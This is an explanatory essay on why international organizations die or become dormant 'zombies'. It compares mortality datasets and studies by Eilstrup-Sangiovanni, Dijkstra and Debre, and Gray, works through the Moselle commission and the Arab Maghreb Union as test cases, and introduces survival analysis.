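# Why international organizations die or become zombies

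## What an international organization is and when it counts as dead

An international organization is a body that three or more states set up by agreement, with regular meetings and a permanent secretariat, the staff who run it from day to day. The United Nations is the best known. Most are much smaller and deal with one subject, such as postal rates, the traffic on a river or the trade in a single commodity. The oldest still operating, the Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine, dates from the Congress of Vienna in 1815, and states have founded more than 500 others since. By the widest count, about two in five of these organizations no longer exist. Scholars call some of the survivors zombies because they still meet or keep staff but make little progress on the work they exist to do.

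The exact share depends on how a researcher defines death. An organization is both a legal entity and an office with people in it, and the two can end years apart.

### Who can end one

Every international organization has a founding treaty or similar agreement that sets out its tasks (the mandate) and how its members make decisions. The members are states, and they all meet in a session called the plenary. Between sessions, a secretariat carries on the work under an executive head, usually called the secretary-general or director-general. Members provide most of the money, often through assessed contributions, which are shares of the budget they are legally bound to pay. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) describes one exception, a European commission for the Danube founded in 1856, which collected its own dues from ships and had its own police and courts.

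Her definition excludes bodies with only two member states, organizations whose members are mainly private groups, and temporary tribunals such as the one for the former Yugoslavia. It also excludes "emanations", organizations that other international organizations create. Shanks and co-authors, who included emanations in a 1996 study, held that most international organizations are emanations, and found that between 1981 and 1992 these died at a higher rate than organizations founded directly by states. Mortality figures for treaty-based organizations therefore leave out the larger group, which is also the one more likely to die.

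An organization's members hold the power to end it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can terminate it if all of them consent, and many founding treaties have their own dissolution clause. Withdrawals can also end an organization, because it no longer meets the definition once only two members remain. The secretariat can lobby but has no vote. Member governments must agree to close an organization but can neglect it without deciding anything, which probably helps explain why so many fade without being dissolved.

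### Why scholars expected them to last

For decades, most scholars of international relations thought that international organizations would rarely end. Susan Strange, a British political economist, expressed this assumption in the title of a 1998 work, *Why Do International Organisations Never Die?* The reasoning behind it owes much to Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which explained why states might keep an institution long after the conditions that produced it had gone.

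Keohane concluded that institutions "tend to evolve rather than to die", and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds four reasons for this in his work and that of the writers who followed him. Building a new institution takes more resources than maintaining an old one. An existing institution also becomes more useful with use, because people learn how to work it and each state that adjusts to its rules makes them more valuable to the others. Governments and firms then make investments that pay off only if the rules stay in place. Finally, existing staff and procedures can take on another issue with little extra effort, so states with a new problem should prefer to expand an institution they already have.

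The argument that international institutions last holds only while their benefits exceed the cost of keeping them. Realists, who regard these institutions as instruments of powerful states, disagreed from the start and expected them to appear and disappear as the balance of power shifted.

Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, distinguish two kinds of trouble that an organization may survive. It may lack demand, because its members no longer need the cooperation it was built for, or supply, because they still need the cooperation but get too little of it. In either case, the member states or the staff may keep the organization going, which gives four mechanisms of survival.

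When demand disappears, member states may find that the organization has assets they can reuse. In the standard example, NATO's members used its command structure and habits of joint planning for crisis management after the Cold War. Staff can also look for new tasks, usually with help from friendly governments. UN secretaries-general and their officials made peacekeeping a core activity, although the drafters of the UN Charter had not foreseen it.

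When the problem is what an organization supplies, the difficulty of replacing it protects it. Negotiating a new treaty takes a long time and the outcome is uncertain, so governments put up with mediocre results. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, whom Dijkstra and Debre cite, found that even unhappy states rarely create a new organization as long as the old one performs above some minimum. Staff can also resist. They run publicity campaigns and recruit sympathetic members to defend the institution and their own jobs.

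All four have limits. Assets that suit only one job lose their value when the job is done, and performance can fall so low that a new treaty seems worth the effort. Staff need allies and capable leadership before they can adapt or resist. Dijkstra and Debre argue that the mechanisms are much stronger in large organizations than in small ones, since a five-person secretariat has few assets to reuse and few staff who can resist.

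The theory also has difficulty defining survival. The article describes the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation, set up in 1948 to administer Marshall Plan aid, as an organization that states repurposed once Western Europe had recovered. It later lists the same organization as having died in 1961. Both descriptions are defensible, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took its place that year.

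### Five ways to die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni took five categories from international law and sorted the dead organizations she had found into them.

| Way of dying | What happens | Example | Deaths, 1815–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A new organization with a different membership, mandate or function takes over | The United Nations replaced the League of Nations in 1946 | 61 |
| Dissolution | The members agree to end it | Warsaw Pact, 1991 | 58 |
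| Desuetude | The members stop using it but never formally end it | Elbe and Oder river commissions, after 1936 | 48 |
| Merger or absorption | It joins with another organization or disappears into one | Two European space organizations formed the European Space Agency in 1975 | 40 |
| Expiry | The founding treaty runs out | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 | 4 |

For another six she could not establish how the end came. (These figures add up to 217, one short of her total of 218.)

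Replacement is the largest group of deaths, which is some evidence against the claim that states prefer reform to starting again. But replacements and mergers, which together make up 101 of the deaths (46 percent), both continue some of the cooperation under a new treaty. Keohane's argument therefore seems to hold better for cooperation than for the organizations themselves.

Replacing an organization differs from renaming it only in degree. Lawyers call replacement "succession" and look for real change in membership or mandate. When the Union of American Republics became the Organization of American States in 1948, little changed except the name, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts them as one continuous organization. Central Asian governments renamed their economic community in 2001, the Eurasian Economic Community absorbed it in 2005, and the Eurasian Economic Union replaced that body in 2015.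 Under her rules, the absorption and the replacement count as deaths, but the renaming does not.

How an organization ended is also a separate question from why it ended. After African states created the Organization of African Unity in 1963, an older body, the Conference of Independent African States, gradually fell out of use. The new rival had displaced it, but nobody formally transferred the older body's functions, so this case does not count as a replacement.

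Death by desuetude is harder to date than the other four kinds because no single event marks it. Germany withdrew from several river commissions on 14 November 1936, and the Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, though no one ever dissolved them (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020, *What kills international organisations?*). Researchers therefore need a cut-off, and the usual one comes from the academic project behind Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, the list most counts start from. *Codebook for Correlates of War 2 International Governmental Organizations Data Set* (Pevehouse and Nordstrom 2003) follows an older rule that an organization is dead after ten consecutive years without a plenary. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also uses ten years but looks for any sign of activity, and reports that most organizations inactive for that long stay inactive.

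Counting an organization as dead after ten years without a plenary meeting settles most cases, though not all. Pevehouse and Nordstrom date the end of the African Groundnut Council to 1990 but note that it possibly restarted in 2002. The Arab Maghreb Union, a bloc of five North African states, is harder to classify because published accounts conflict. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, drawing on work by Julia Gray, writes that its meetings stopped in 1994 and its activities resumed in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre write that it has not met since 2007, and they count it as dead from that year although its secretariat still operates. The rule also delays the recording of deaths. An organization that held its last plenary in 2010 could not count as dead before 2020, so every dataset that uses the rule undercounts desuetude in its final decade.

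### How old they were

Organizations that die tend to die young. The average age at death in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data is 23 years. Of the 218 deaths, 47 (22 percent) came within ten years of founding, and 51 percent came within twenty.

The 23-year average covers only organizations that have died, and the living ones may last for centuries, as she points out, so it is not the life expectancy of a new organization. The average is also low partly because states founded most of these organizations after 1945, and none of those could have been older than about 70 by 2015. Older organizations did better than the average suggests. Of 24 that date from before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

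### Why the totals differ

Published estimates of the share of international organizations that have died include 39, 34 and 26 percent. The highest comes from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who counted 218 deaths by 2015 among 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, including all five ways of dying. She started from the Correlates of War list, removed twelve bodies that did not meet her definition and added about forty that were missing. Her follow-up article gives 216 of 561 as of 2016. The count fell despite the extra year, presumably because she had corrected some entries.

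The 34 percent figure (178 of 528) is her reading of an earlier version of the Correlates of War list, which stops in 2005. She says that list also counts replaced and merged organizations as dead. If so, the gap between 34 and 39 percent would come from the extra decade and her changes to the list.

Dijkstra and Debre use the newer version of the same list and find that 140 of 534 organizations died, or 26 percent. This version runs nine years longer than the earlier one, to 2014, but yields fewer deaths because Dijkstra and Debre count only the organizations in its "dead" column. Pevehouse and Nordstrom use that column for organizations that simply ceased operations, and code separately those that were replaced, integrated or merged. Dijkstra and Debre exclude the latter because, they argue, the mechanisms of survival concern threats to an organization's existence, and a body that continues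 inside another one or under a new name faced no such threat.

Taking the replacements and mergers out of the 218 leaves 110 known deaths with no formal heir, about 20 percent of 561. That is well below the lower figure of 26 percent, so the two datasets disagree about particular organizations as well as about rules. Part of the problem is that the "dead" column includes bodies whose work passed to another body. For example, it includes the committee of legal experts that drafted air law between the wars, though a committee of the International Civil Aviation Organization took over its functions. A fair reading is that between a fifth and a quarter of all organizations ended without a formal heir, and that the figure of two in five includes many whose work continued elsewhere.

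Some of the disagreement comes from error, which is hard to avoid with hundreds of obscure bodies. Pevehouse and Nordstrom relied on the verbs in their reference sources, treating an organization as dead if it was "superseded" or "merged" and as alive if it was "reorganized" or "reconstituted". *IGO overview of changes in v2.3*, a working log for a later version, records corrections made after further checks. The earlier codebook listed the Andean Parliament as ending in 1989, but it was still alive. A second round of checks changed the entries for about seventy more organizations. The log also contains an instruction to treat any organization as alive unless somebody had confirmed its death, so the dataset will have missed some organizations that ended quietly.

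### Major and minor organizations

A raw percentage gives the League of Nations the same weight as the International Wool Study Group, so Dijkstra and Debre separate major organizations from minor ones. They count an organization as major if half of all existing states belonged to it at some point, it had strong powers such as adjudication, or it had at least 50 staff. They set these thresholds low to avoid excluding older organizations that did important work in their day.

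Of the 153 major organizations, 16 (10 percent) had died, compared with 124 of the 381 minor ones (33 percent). Of the three tests, staff size matters most. Only one of the 49 organizations with 300 or more staff had died. All eleven organizations that passed every test were still alive.

These are raw rates, and gaps in the data affect them. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, but it was first classed as minor because the sources had no data on its staff or the strength of its powers, and its 23 members were too few to pass the membership test. Dijkstra and Debre noticed this when they checked the list by hand, and they moved it into the major group along with the Inter-Allied Rhineland High Commission, which supervised the occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War. They then reclassified the League of Nations and the International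 Institute of Agriculture from replaced to dead, since the bodies that followed them differed in mandate, membership and seat, and they added the Arab Maghreb Union. These changes brought the total to 21.

| Major organization | Years | Main cause, according to Dijkstra and Debre |
|---|---|---|
| Commission for the revision of the lists of diseases and causes of death | 1900–1948 | More ambitious order after the Second World War |
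| International Institute of Agriculture | 1905–1946 | More ambitious order after the war |
| International Office of Public Hygiene | 1907–1946 | More ambitious order after the war |
| Central Bureau of the International Map of the World | 1909–1953 | More ambitious order after the war |
| Inter-Allied Rhineland High Commission | 1919–1934 | Mandate expired |
| League of Nations | 1919–1946 | More ambitious order after the war |
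| International Technical Committee of Legal Experts on Air Questions | 1926–1947 | More ambitious order after the war |
| Commonwealth Air Transport Council | 1945–1991 | Decline of the leading state |
| International Refugee Organization | 1946–1952 | Mandate partly fulfilled |
| Organisation for European Economic Cooperation | 1948–1961 | Mandate fulfilled |
| Council for Mutual Economic Aid | 1949–1991 | Decline of the leading state |
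| Warsaw Treaty Organization | 1955–1991 | Decline of the leading state |
| Western European Union | 1955–2011 | Competing organization |
| Central American Research Institute for Industry | 1956–1998 | Mismanagement |
| European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) | 1958–1992 | None given |
| African and Malagasy Coffee Organisation | 1960–2007 | Withdrawal of a key state, then privatization |
| Moselle commission | 1963–2004 | None given |
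| International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) | 1964–2001 | Privatization |
| Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics | 1974–1988 | Competing organization |
| Kagera River organization | 1977–2004 | War in the host country |
| Arab Maghreb Union | 1989–2007 | Conflict between members |

With these changes, the death rate among major organizations rises from 10 to about 14 percent (21 of 155), still less than half the rate among minor ones. Dijkstra and Debre attribute twelve of the cases to supply-side causes and seven to demand-side causes, so states mostly still wanted the cooperation but gave up on the particular body meant to provide it.

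Which organizations belong on the list is a matter of judgment. Dijkstra and Debre exclude nine other major organizations, including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the Organization of African Unity, because they see them as having merely developed under another name or inside another body. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts at least three of the nine as dead: the two space organizations that merged in 1975 and the International Bureau of Education, which UNESCO absorbed. Intelsat is among the nine but also on the list of the dead. The two studies also disagree about the International Refugee Organization. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers it a textbook case of replacement, since the UN High Commissioner for Refugees continued many of its activities, while Dijkstra and Debre hold that it died because much of its work was done.

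### Two organizations that are not dead

Two entries on the list have no cause of death beside them, and there is a simple reason for that. Both organizations still exist.

Six Western European states created Euratom in 1957, alongside the European Economic Community, to develop civil nuclear power. Pevehouse and Nordstrom list it as formed in 1958 and terminated in 1992. They give the same final year to the Economic Community and to the European Coal and Steel Community, and they start the European Union in 1993. They seem to have treated the creation of the Union as the end of all three older communities. That is ten years too early for the Coal and Steel Community, whose treaty ran until 2002. It is wrong for Euratom, whose treaty has no end date and remains in force. Euratom shares its institutions with the European Union but has its own legal personality. The agreement under which the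 United Kingdom left the Union in January 2020 also explicitly provides for its withdrawal from Euratom, 28 years after the listed termination.

France, Germany and Luxembourg deal with pollution in the Moselle through a small body, the Moselle commission. Its protocol dates from 20 December 1961 and entered into force on 1 July 1962, according to ECOLEX's treaty record, *Protocol concerning the Constitution of an International Commission* (1961). In 2003 Pevehouse and Nordstrom still listed the commission as alive. The newer version of the list gives 2004 as its year of death, and Dijkstra and Debre say they cannot see why.

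A likely source of the confusion is the yearbook of the Union of International Associations. Its entry, *International Commission for the Protection of the Moselle*, ends with the remark that the commission "no longer exists in practice although the protocols are still in place". According to the same entry, the commission always meets together with a twin commission for the river Saar, under a separate protocol of the same date, so anyone looking for a Moselle commission that acts alone will not find one.

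The joint body is nevertheless active. It held its 58th plenary in Nancy in December 2019, according to its own press release, CIPMS (2019). It met again in Luxembourg in December 2024 and decided to hold a pollution-alarm exercise the following autumn, according to the neighbouring Rhine commission, ICPR (2024), which also mentions a secretariat in the German town of Konz. The Moselle commission has three member states, regular plenaries, a permanent office and protocols in force, so it meets every criterion in the codebook.

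Without these two, 19 major deaths remain. Two more are debatable, because the Arab Maghreb Union has a working secretariat and a small intergovernmental body with an annual assembly still oversees what used to be Intelsat. Dijkstra and Debre claim only that the true number is between one and two dozen, and the count stays within that range after all of these corrections.

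## Zombie organizations and how dormancy is measured

Counts of dead organizations leave out the ones that stopped achieving anything but never closed. Most datasets code an organization as 1 for every year after its founding, however little it does. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) cites the Organization of Central American States, which folded after 1973 and returned under a new name only in 1993. In a 2002 study of regional organizations and democracy, Jon Pevehouse still treated it as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992. If many organizations in a dataset are idle, estimates of what membership achieves will be too low.

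Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts organizations into three groups. A living organization holds at least one meeting a year and makes some progress on its mandate, while a zombie meets but makes little progress. A dead organization never meets and shows no visible activity, although it may still have a secretariat on paper. Her dead group therefore includes organizations that have fallen into desuetude, but she doesn't require a ten-year wait before counting them.

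Some organizations only look like zombies. A busy secretariat may produce reports and rules that change very little, but it is ineffective rather than dormant. Governments may also keep an organization in reserve. The Regional Security System in the Caribbean, founded in 1982, has done little since the invasion of Grenada in 1983 apart from occasional military exercises, and Gray thinks such standby arrangements are more common in security than in trade. Other organizations have changed purpose. West African governments founded the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in 1975 to integrate their economies. They never liberalized trade much, but from 1990 they used ECOWAS for peacekeeping, with more success.

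### Coding seventy trade organizations

To compare results, Gray needed organizations with the same goal. From the Correlates of War list, she kept only the 70 that aim at free trade among their members, observed between 1948 and 2013. They lasted 19 years on average. She coded each organization separately for each year, based on whether it was active and how much its members traded with one another.

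Evidence of activity comes from the Yearbook of International Organizations, with a news digest as a check. Trade needs a benchmark, because two large neighbours will trade heavily whatever their officials do. Economists usually take one from a gravity model, in which trade rises with the size of two economies and falls with the distance between them:

ln(trade) = a + b₁ ln(GDP of importer) + b₂ ln(GDP of exporter) + b₃ ln(distance between capitals) + b₄ (shared border) + b₅ (common language) + b₆ (shared colonial past)

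Gray fits the model to pairs of countries, subtracts predicted from actual trade, and adds up the differences for all pairs within an organization. A total of zero means that the members trade as much as their size and location would suggest without any agreement. She reads a negative total as a sign that something, possibly political, is holding trade back. Her written rules are then short:

- An organization is dead in any year when the Yearbook omits it or lists it as inactive, regardless of trade.
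- It is a zombie if the Yearbook lists it or records a meeting, but its members trade less than predicted.
- It is alive if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted.
- Every organization counts as alive in its founding year.

Suppose that countries A, B and C found a trade community in 2000. For 2005 the model predicts trade of $400 million between A and B, $250 million between A and C, and $150 million between B and C, or $800 million in all. The actual figures are $480 million, $120 million and $80 million, a total of $680 million. A and B did better than expected and the ministers met twice, but the community is $120 million short and counts as a zombie. (Gray's model works in logarithms. Dollars are easier to follow.)

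| Year | Yearbook | Predicted trade ($m) | Actual trade ($m) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Founded | 740 | 650 | Alive |
| 2005 | Two meetings | 800 | 680 | Zombie |
| 2006 | Two meetings | 820 | 850 | Alive |
| 2010 | Inactive | 900 | 960 | Dead |

Suppose that trade rose in 2006 only because A opened a copper mine and sold the ore to B. The community would be classified as alive again even though its secretariat did nothing new. It would then be classified as dead in 2010, when trade was at a record high.

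The written rules have no code for a body that the Yearbook lists as active but without a meeting if its members trade well. A summary grid in the same article classifies bodies that seldom meet as alive if trade is high, which conflicts with the written rule that inactive bodies are dead regardless of trade. Gray probably applied the written rule, which is more detailed.

Gray's headline result is that about 52 percent of the organizations are alive, 38 percent are zombies and 10 percent are dead. These percentages must be shares of organization-years, because she describes them in the body of the article as shares "across various years" and her regressions treat each organization in each year as one observation. Dijkstra and Debre repeat them as shares of the 70 organizations. In Gray's figures, an organization that was active for ten years and idle for the next ten adds equally to the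 alive and zombie shares, and long-lived organizations count for more than short-lived ones. The trade organizations therefore spent about 38 percent of their recorded years as zombies, but the share that were zombies at any one date could be higher or lower.

### Why staff might keep an organization alive

Gray's explanation starts with a labour market in which several organizations in the same region, often with overlapping membership, compete for the same small pool of capable officials. Those officials prefer a pleasant, safe city and a job in which they can get something done. An organization that fails to attract them gradually loses the ability to prepare meetings, collect statistics, check whether governments keep their promises or explain customs procedures to firms, even if its treaty is as ambitious as its neighbour's.

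Good officials also need autonomy, because if member governments can interfere with every decision, the work will stop and start as their politics change. Gray therefore expects organizations to stay alive when they can recruit talented staff and those staff can carry out policy on their own authority.

She measures autonomy on a scale by Yoram Haftel that runs from 0 to 5. An organization scores 0 if it has no supranational institutions and 1 if its institutions have only a nominal role. It scores 2 if they gather information and give advice, 3 if they can amend proposals, and 4 if they can veto them, as in the European Union. It scores 5 if they are the main place where decisions are made. The Andean Community moved from 2 to 3 after reforms in 1993. The scores reflect what happens in practice, which is often less than the treaty provides for.

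Gray has no direct measure of staff quality, so she uses a sign of how attractive a posting is: the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for working in difficult cities, compared with other headquarters cities in the same region. The international organizations do not pay these premiums themselves. The premium was zero in Brussels, 25 percent in Jakarta and 50 percent in Freetown. In Lusaka, the seat of a large African trade bloc called COMESA, it rose from 10 percent in 1997 to 20 percent in 2007. There was no premium in Gaborone, the seat of SADC, a rival bloc that shares several members with COMESA.

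The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), founded in 1973, is her main example. Its members put the secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to recognize the role of the country's prime minister, Forbes Burnham, in founding the organization. Guyana was not especially poor for the region, though its income per head in 1960 was already lower than in Jamaica, Barbados or Trinidad. It then fell much further behind, and violent crime in Georgetown rose. By 2007 the hardship premium there was 25 percent. CARICOM's consultants reported in 2012 that the secretariat had once attracted the "cream of the crop" but now struggled to fill senior posts. Young recruits stayed just long enough to improve their CVs, and many of the committed senior staff were past retirement age.

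The regressions mostly fit the theory. Gray estimates how each factor shifts the odds that an organization is a zombie, or dead, rather than alive. With both measures in the model, an organization in a city like Georgetown has about five times the odds of being a zombie as one in a city with no premium. One step up the autonomy scale cuts those odds by about 95 percent, an effect so large that a few organizations at the top of the scale may account for much of it. Gray also finds fewer zombies among organizations with richer members.

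The evidence weakens when Gray tests each condition separately against the other two combined. Difficult cities still have more zombies, but their link with death is no longer statistically significant. Low autonomy is still linked to death, but its link with zombie status disappears. The remaining links are modest, since she counts results as significant at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent. The number of rival organizations in the region has no significant effect in any of these models, which fits poorly with a theory about competition for staff. Gray also classes the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as living, despite its autonomy score of 1 and a headquarters city with the same premium as Georgetown.

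### Trade, poverty and weak design

Trade among members is a doubtful measure of what a secretariat does. Firms do the trading, and most countries belong to several trade agreements at once, so nobody can tell which agreement is responsible for the trade. The errors in a gravity model, as economists usually estimate it, also average out to zero, so some groups of countries will trade less than the model predicts however well their officials work. The share of organizations classed as zombies therefore depends partly on where Gray set the cutoff.

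Gray accepts that secretariats cannot make firms trade, but argues that they can help remove political obstacles, and that doing as well as a model that leaves out the agreement is a low standard. She also compares her codes with three other scores of how such organizations perform, including a survey of experts. The four agree closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, is 0.83), which is decent evidence that the codes capture something real. This agreement doesn't resolve the problem of ECOWAS, which may fail the trade test while its peacekeepers are at work. To allow for organizations that are active in areas other than trade, Gray adds a measure of bureaucratic transparency, but an inactive organization can also be transparent.

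Hardship pay has a different weakness. A difficult city is usually in a poor or violent country, and poverty and violence can damage a trade organization in many ways unrelated to recruitment. Gray controls for the members' combined GDP and for armed disputes between them, compares organizations within the same region, and in some models replaces hardship pay with the number of flights to the city. The results hold up. But combined GDP is a poor measure of conditions in the host country, and well-connected airports tend to be in richer places too. Hardship pay also reflects what American diplomats dislike, which may differ from what a Barbadian economist dislikes. The regressions support the claim that location matters. The claim that it matters through the quality of the staff is still mainly an inference, and CARICOM is the best evidence for it.

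The most serious doubt is that governments may give a secretariat little power because they want a weak organization, in which case low autonomy and low activity have the same cause. Terry Moe made a similar argument about American public agencies, where opponents of an agency help to write its rules. Gray replies that no one forces states to create an international organization, and that they would hardly rent a building and hire staff for one they expected to fail. The Mano River Union in West Africa, which has barely operated since the 1990s, began with a friendship between the presidents of Liberia and Sierra Leone. CARICOM's founders also could not have foreseen what would happen to Georgetown.

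She also controls for how similarly the members vote at the UN, and she uses a measure of autonomy in practice so that treaty design does not determine the result. But governments that lose interest in an organization will probably stop deferring to its staff, so low autonomy in practice could be an early symptom of decline rather than a cause.

### Comparing an organization with its own past

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, August 2026), a brief for the United Nations University, drops the trade test. Officials diagnosing an organization pick indicators that suit its work, such as cases resolved for a court or loans for a bank. In the general version, they track meetings and activities, meaning outputs such as decisions, reports and monitoring. They then check whether each indicator is falling, stable or rising compared with the organization's own recent record. The combination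 points to one of four states: life, stagnation, change or decline. An earlier essay, *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), used almost the same four.

| | Meetings falling | Meetings stable | Meetings rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activities falling** | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |
| **Activities stable** | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| **Activities rising** | Change | Change | Life (growth) |

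The next question is what causes the dormancy, since the cause determines which remedies could work. New staff will not help if members are unwilling to authorize anything important, nor will a new treaty help if members want action that the secretariat cannot deliver.

The new method suits any kind of organization, and it does not penalize a small technical body for meeting less often than the European Union. But a body that has done almost nothing for twenty years is stable by its own standards, so the grid alone would place it under "life". Gray therefore treats organizations whose activity stays low as stagnant, though she gives no cut-offs for what counts as low. She also has not applied the framework to a large sample, so it does not update the figures of 52, 38 and 10 percent.

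Her Caribbean comparison shows what it can do with a handful of cases. CARICOM moves between change, life and stagnation. It produces plenty of plans and communiqués, but the secretariat cannot enforce them and governments often send delegates who have no authority to commit to anything. Much of the useful work has moved to its specialized agencies, in areas such as public health and disaster management. The Association of Caribbean States, founded in 1994, gave up on economic integration and survives on narrower tasks such as transport and tourism. The healthiest of the group is the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, which has a monetary union and institutions that can draft legislation. All three work with small economies and limited administrations, so those conditions cannot explain the differences. However, the Eastern Caribbean body also has fewer and more similar members, as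 Gray acknowledges, and that might explain its strong institutions as well as its success. (Her example of a dead organization, the West Indies Federation of 1958 to 1962, was a union of territories and would not count as an international organization by the usual definition.)

None of the four states implies that an organization has performed well or badly. Gray argues that dormancy can be politically useful, because a minimal office preserves legal authority, institutional memory and working contacts at low cost, and governments can revive it when political conditions allow. The Organisation for European Economic Cooperation stagnated in the late 1950s, but members used its meetings to negotiate the creation of the OECD. Gray also classes the World Bank as stagnant in the 1950s, before George Woods became its president.

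Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that most organizations inactive for ten years stay inactive, which suggests that revival is the exception. Central America took twenty years to restart its regional organization. The Mano River Union began to meet more often in 1992, which moved it from dead to zombie in Gray's earlier coding, but its members never traded much. Keeping an idle office open may still be worthwhile if it costs little and a new treaty would be hard to negotiate.

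### The Arab Maghreb Union

Dijkstra and Debre count the Arab Maghreb Union as dead from 2007, while Gray's 2018 data list it as a zombie from 1994 and alive again from 2013. Both classifications rely on meeting dates that are partly wrong.

The leaders of Algeria, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia signed the Union's treaty in Marrakesh on 17 February 1989, according to the Algerian Ministry of Foreign Affairs. (Gray gives 1986 in one place and 1988 in another.) All five heads of state must agree to any decision, and Algeria and Morocco are bitter rivals, chiefly over Western Sahara. The heads of state last met in 1994. Libya then refused to take its turn in the rotating presidency, which stayed with Algeria until the end of 2003. A 2001 attempt to hold a summit collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister did not attend.

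Gray writes that the group met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years. Morocco World News (2012) reported that meeting, held in Rabat in February, as one of the five foreign ministers, without their heads of state. The ministers had already met during those eighteen years, at their 29th session in Tripoli, where they reviewed the Union's work in 2009, according to an account on the website of CCME, Morocco's council for its citizens abroad. APS's *Algeria proposes to review system and structures of AMU* (2016) reports that the 34th session opened in Tunis in May 2016. The Algerian ministry lists that session as the last, on a page that also covers events of 2024, and accounts from 2026 mention no later one.

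| Part of the Union | Last known activity | Ten years of silence complete |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | 1994 | 2004 |
| Foreign ministers | May 2016 | May 2026 |
| Specialized ministerial committees | February 2019 | February 2029 |
| Secretariat | October 2026 | Still active |

The date of 2007 matches none of these rows. If only summits count as full meetings, the Union counted as dead in 2004 under the usual ten-year test. But the foreign ministers' council also brings together all five members, and it seems the fairer test because the leaders are not on speaking terms. By that test, Dijkstra and Debre were wrong to call the Union dead when they published in 2022 but would be right now, since the ten years ended in May 2026. A researcher who accepts any sign of activity would still call it alive.

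The Arab Maghreb Union's office is open. L'Authentic's *Le Secrétaire général de l'Union du Maghreb arabe reçoit le Président* (2026) reports that the secretary-general, the Tunisian diplomat Tarek Ben Salem, received the head of a regional journalists' association at the Rabat headquarters on 12 October 2026. At a forum in Russia in May, a senior Libyan politician had told him that the Union's institutions needed activating, according to Alwasat's *Takala Discusses Strengthening Cooperation and Addressing Challenges with the Secretary-General* (2026). At the end of 2026 the Union is best described as a zombie, and close to a textbook one, because its executive head receives visitors while no ministers meet.

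The revival that Gray dates to 2013 also looks doubtful. Under her rules, a revival required members to trade as much as the gravity model predicts. Writing in 2026 for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the analyst El Yaaqoubi puts trade within the region at 2 to 5 percent of its total trade, among the lowest shares in the world. The sessions also produced little. Communes Maroc's *Meeting of the AMU foreign ministers* says of the 31st session, in Rabat, that nobody yet knew how the governments meant to achieve the integration they kept calling for.

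El Yaaqoubi blames the treaty, which leaves the secretariat's location, mandate and leadership to the heads of state and has prime ministers meet only "if need be". Because decisions also require unanimity, a quarrel between two governments can block everything. ASEAN's charter, by contrast, fixes the secretariat's mandate and a regular calendar of meetings, which may be why ASEAN stays active with so little autonomy. El Yaaqoubi also argues that Algeria and Morocco wanted an organization they could switch on and off. The evidence for this is the treaty's wording and the two governments' later actions, which falls short of proof. The claim that all activity stopped at once in the early 1990s is wrong, since ministers held sessions after that. But the argument is a plausible answer to Gray's point that states would not bother to create a body they expected to fail, because they might well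 create one they expected to need only occasionally.

Better staff would have helped little, because the members disagreed about whether the Union should do anything at all. Algeria's foreign minister has described it as "in a coma", and in spring 2024 Algeria, Tunisia and Libya began holding their own meetings. TRENDS MENA reported that they planned to do so every three months, without Morocco or Mauritania. All five governments nevertheless agreed on Ben Salem's appointment, which began that June. Moroccan reservations had delayed it for more than a year, according to Al Majalla's *After months of tussling, everyone's a winner at the Maghreb Union*. His three-year term ends in mid-2027, when the members will have to agree again or leave the post empty.

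## Which organizations die: the statistical evidence

The history of the Arab Maghreb Union alone does not show whether its small membership, its weak secretariat or the quarrel between two of its members damaged it. To find out what usually matters, researchers have compared several hundred organizations and looked for traits that the dead ones shared.

### How survival analysis works

Comparing the percentages of older and newer organizations that have died would mislead, because the older ones have had more time to die. An organization founded in 1900 has had more than a century, while one founded in 2000 has had about a quarter of that.

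Survival analysis gets around this by estimating the hazard, which is the risk of dying at a given age among organizations that have reached it. The hazard at age ten, for example, is the share of organizations reaching ten that died that year. An organization that is still alive when the study ends counts among those at risk up to that point and then drops out, without counting as a death.

The usual version is the Cox proportional hazards model:

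hazard at age t = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard of a reference organization at age t, which can vary with age in any pattern. Each x is a characteristic, such as the number of members, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. When two organizations of the same age differ only by one unit in one characteristic, the other terms cancel out and the ratio of their hazards is exp(b). A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, 2 means twice the risk, and 0.5 means half.

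If a typical organization has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, one with a hazard ratio of 2 has a 2 percent chance. After ten years, about 10 percent of the typical organizations and 18 percent of the riskier ones will have died. The difference is a little less than double because the riskier group has fewer survivors each year.

### From coefficients to hazard ratios

In her 2018 article, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni fitted a Cox model to 553 organizations. She compared regional organizations with global ones, and organizations of every other mandate with economic ones.

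The coefficient for Europe is 1.975, and exp(1.975) is about 7.2, so at any given age a European organization was about seven times as likely to die as a global one that was otherwise the same. This estimate is rough, since the coefficient's standard error of 0.576 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 22 for the hazard ratio. The coefficient for membership is −0.032 for each member state. Ten more members therefore lower the hazard by about 27 percent (exp(−0.32) ≈ 0.73), and twenty more lower it by almost half.

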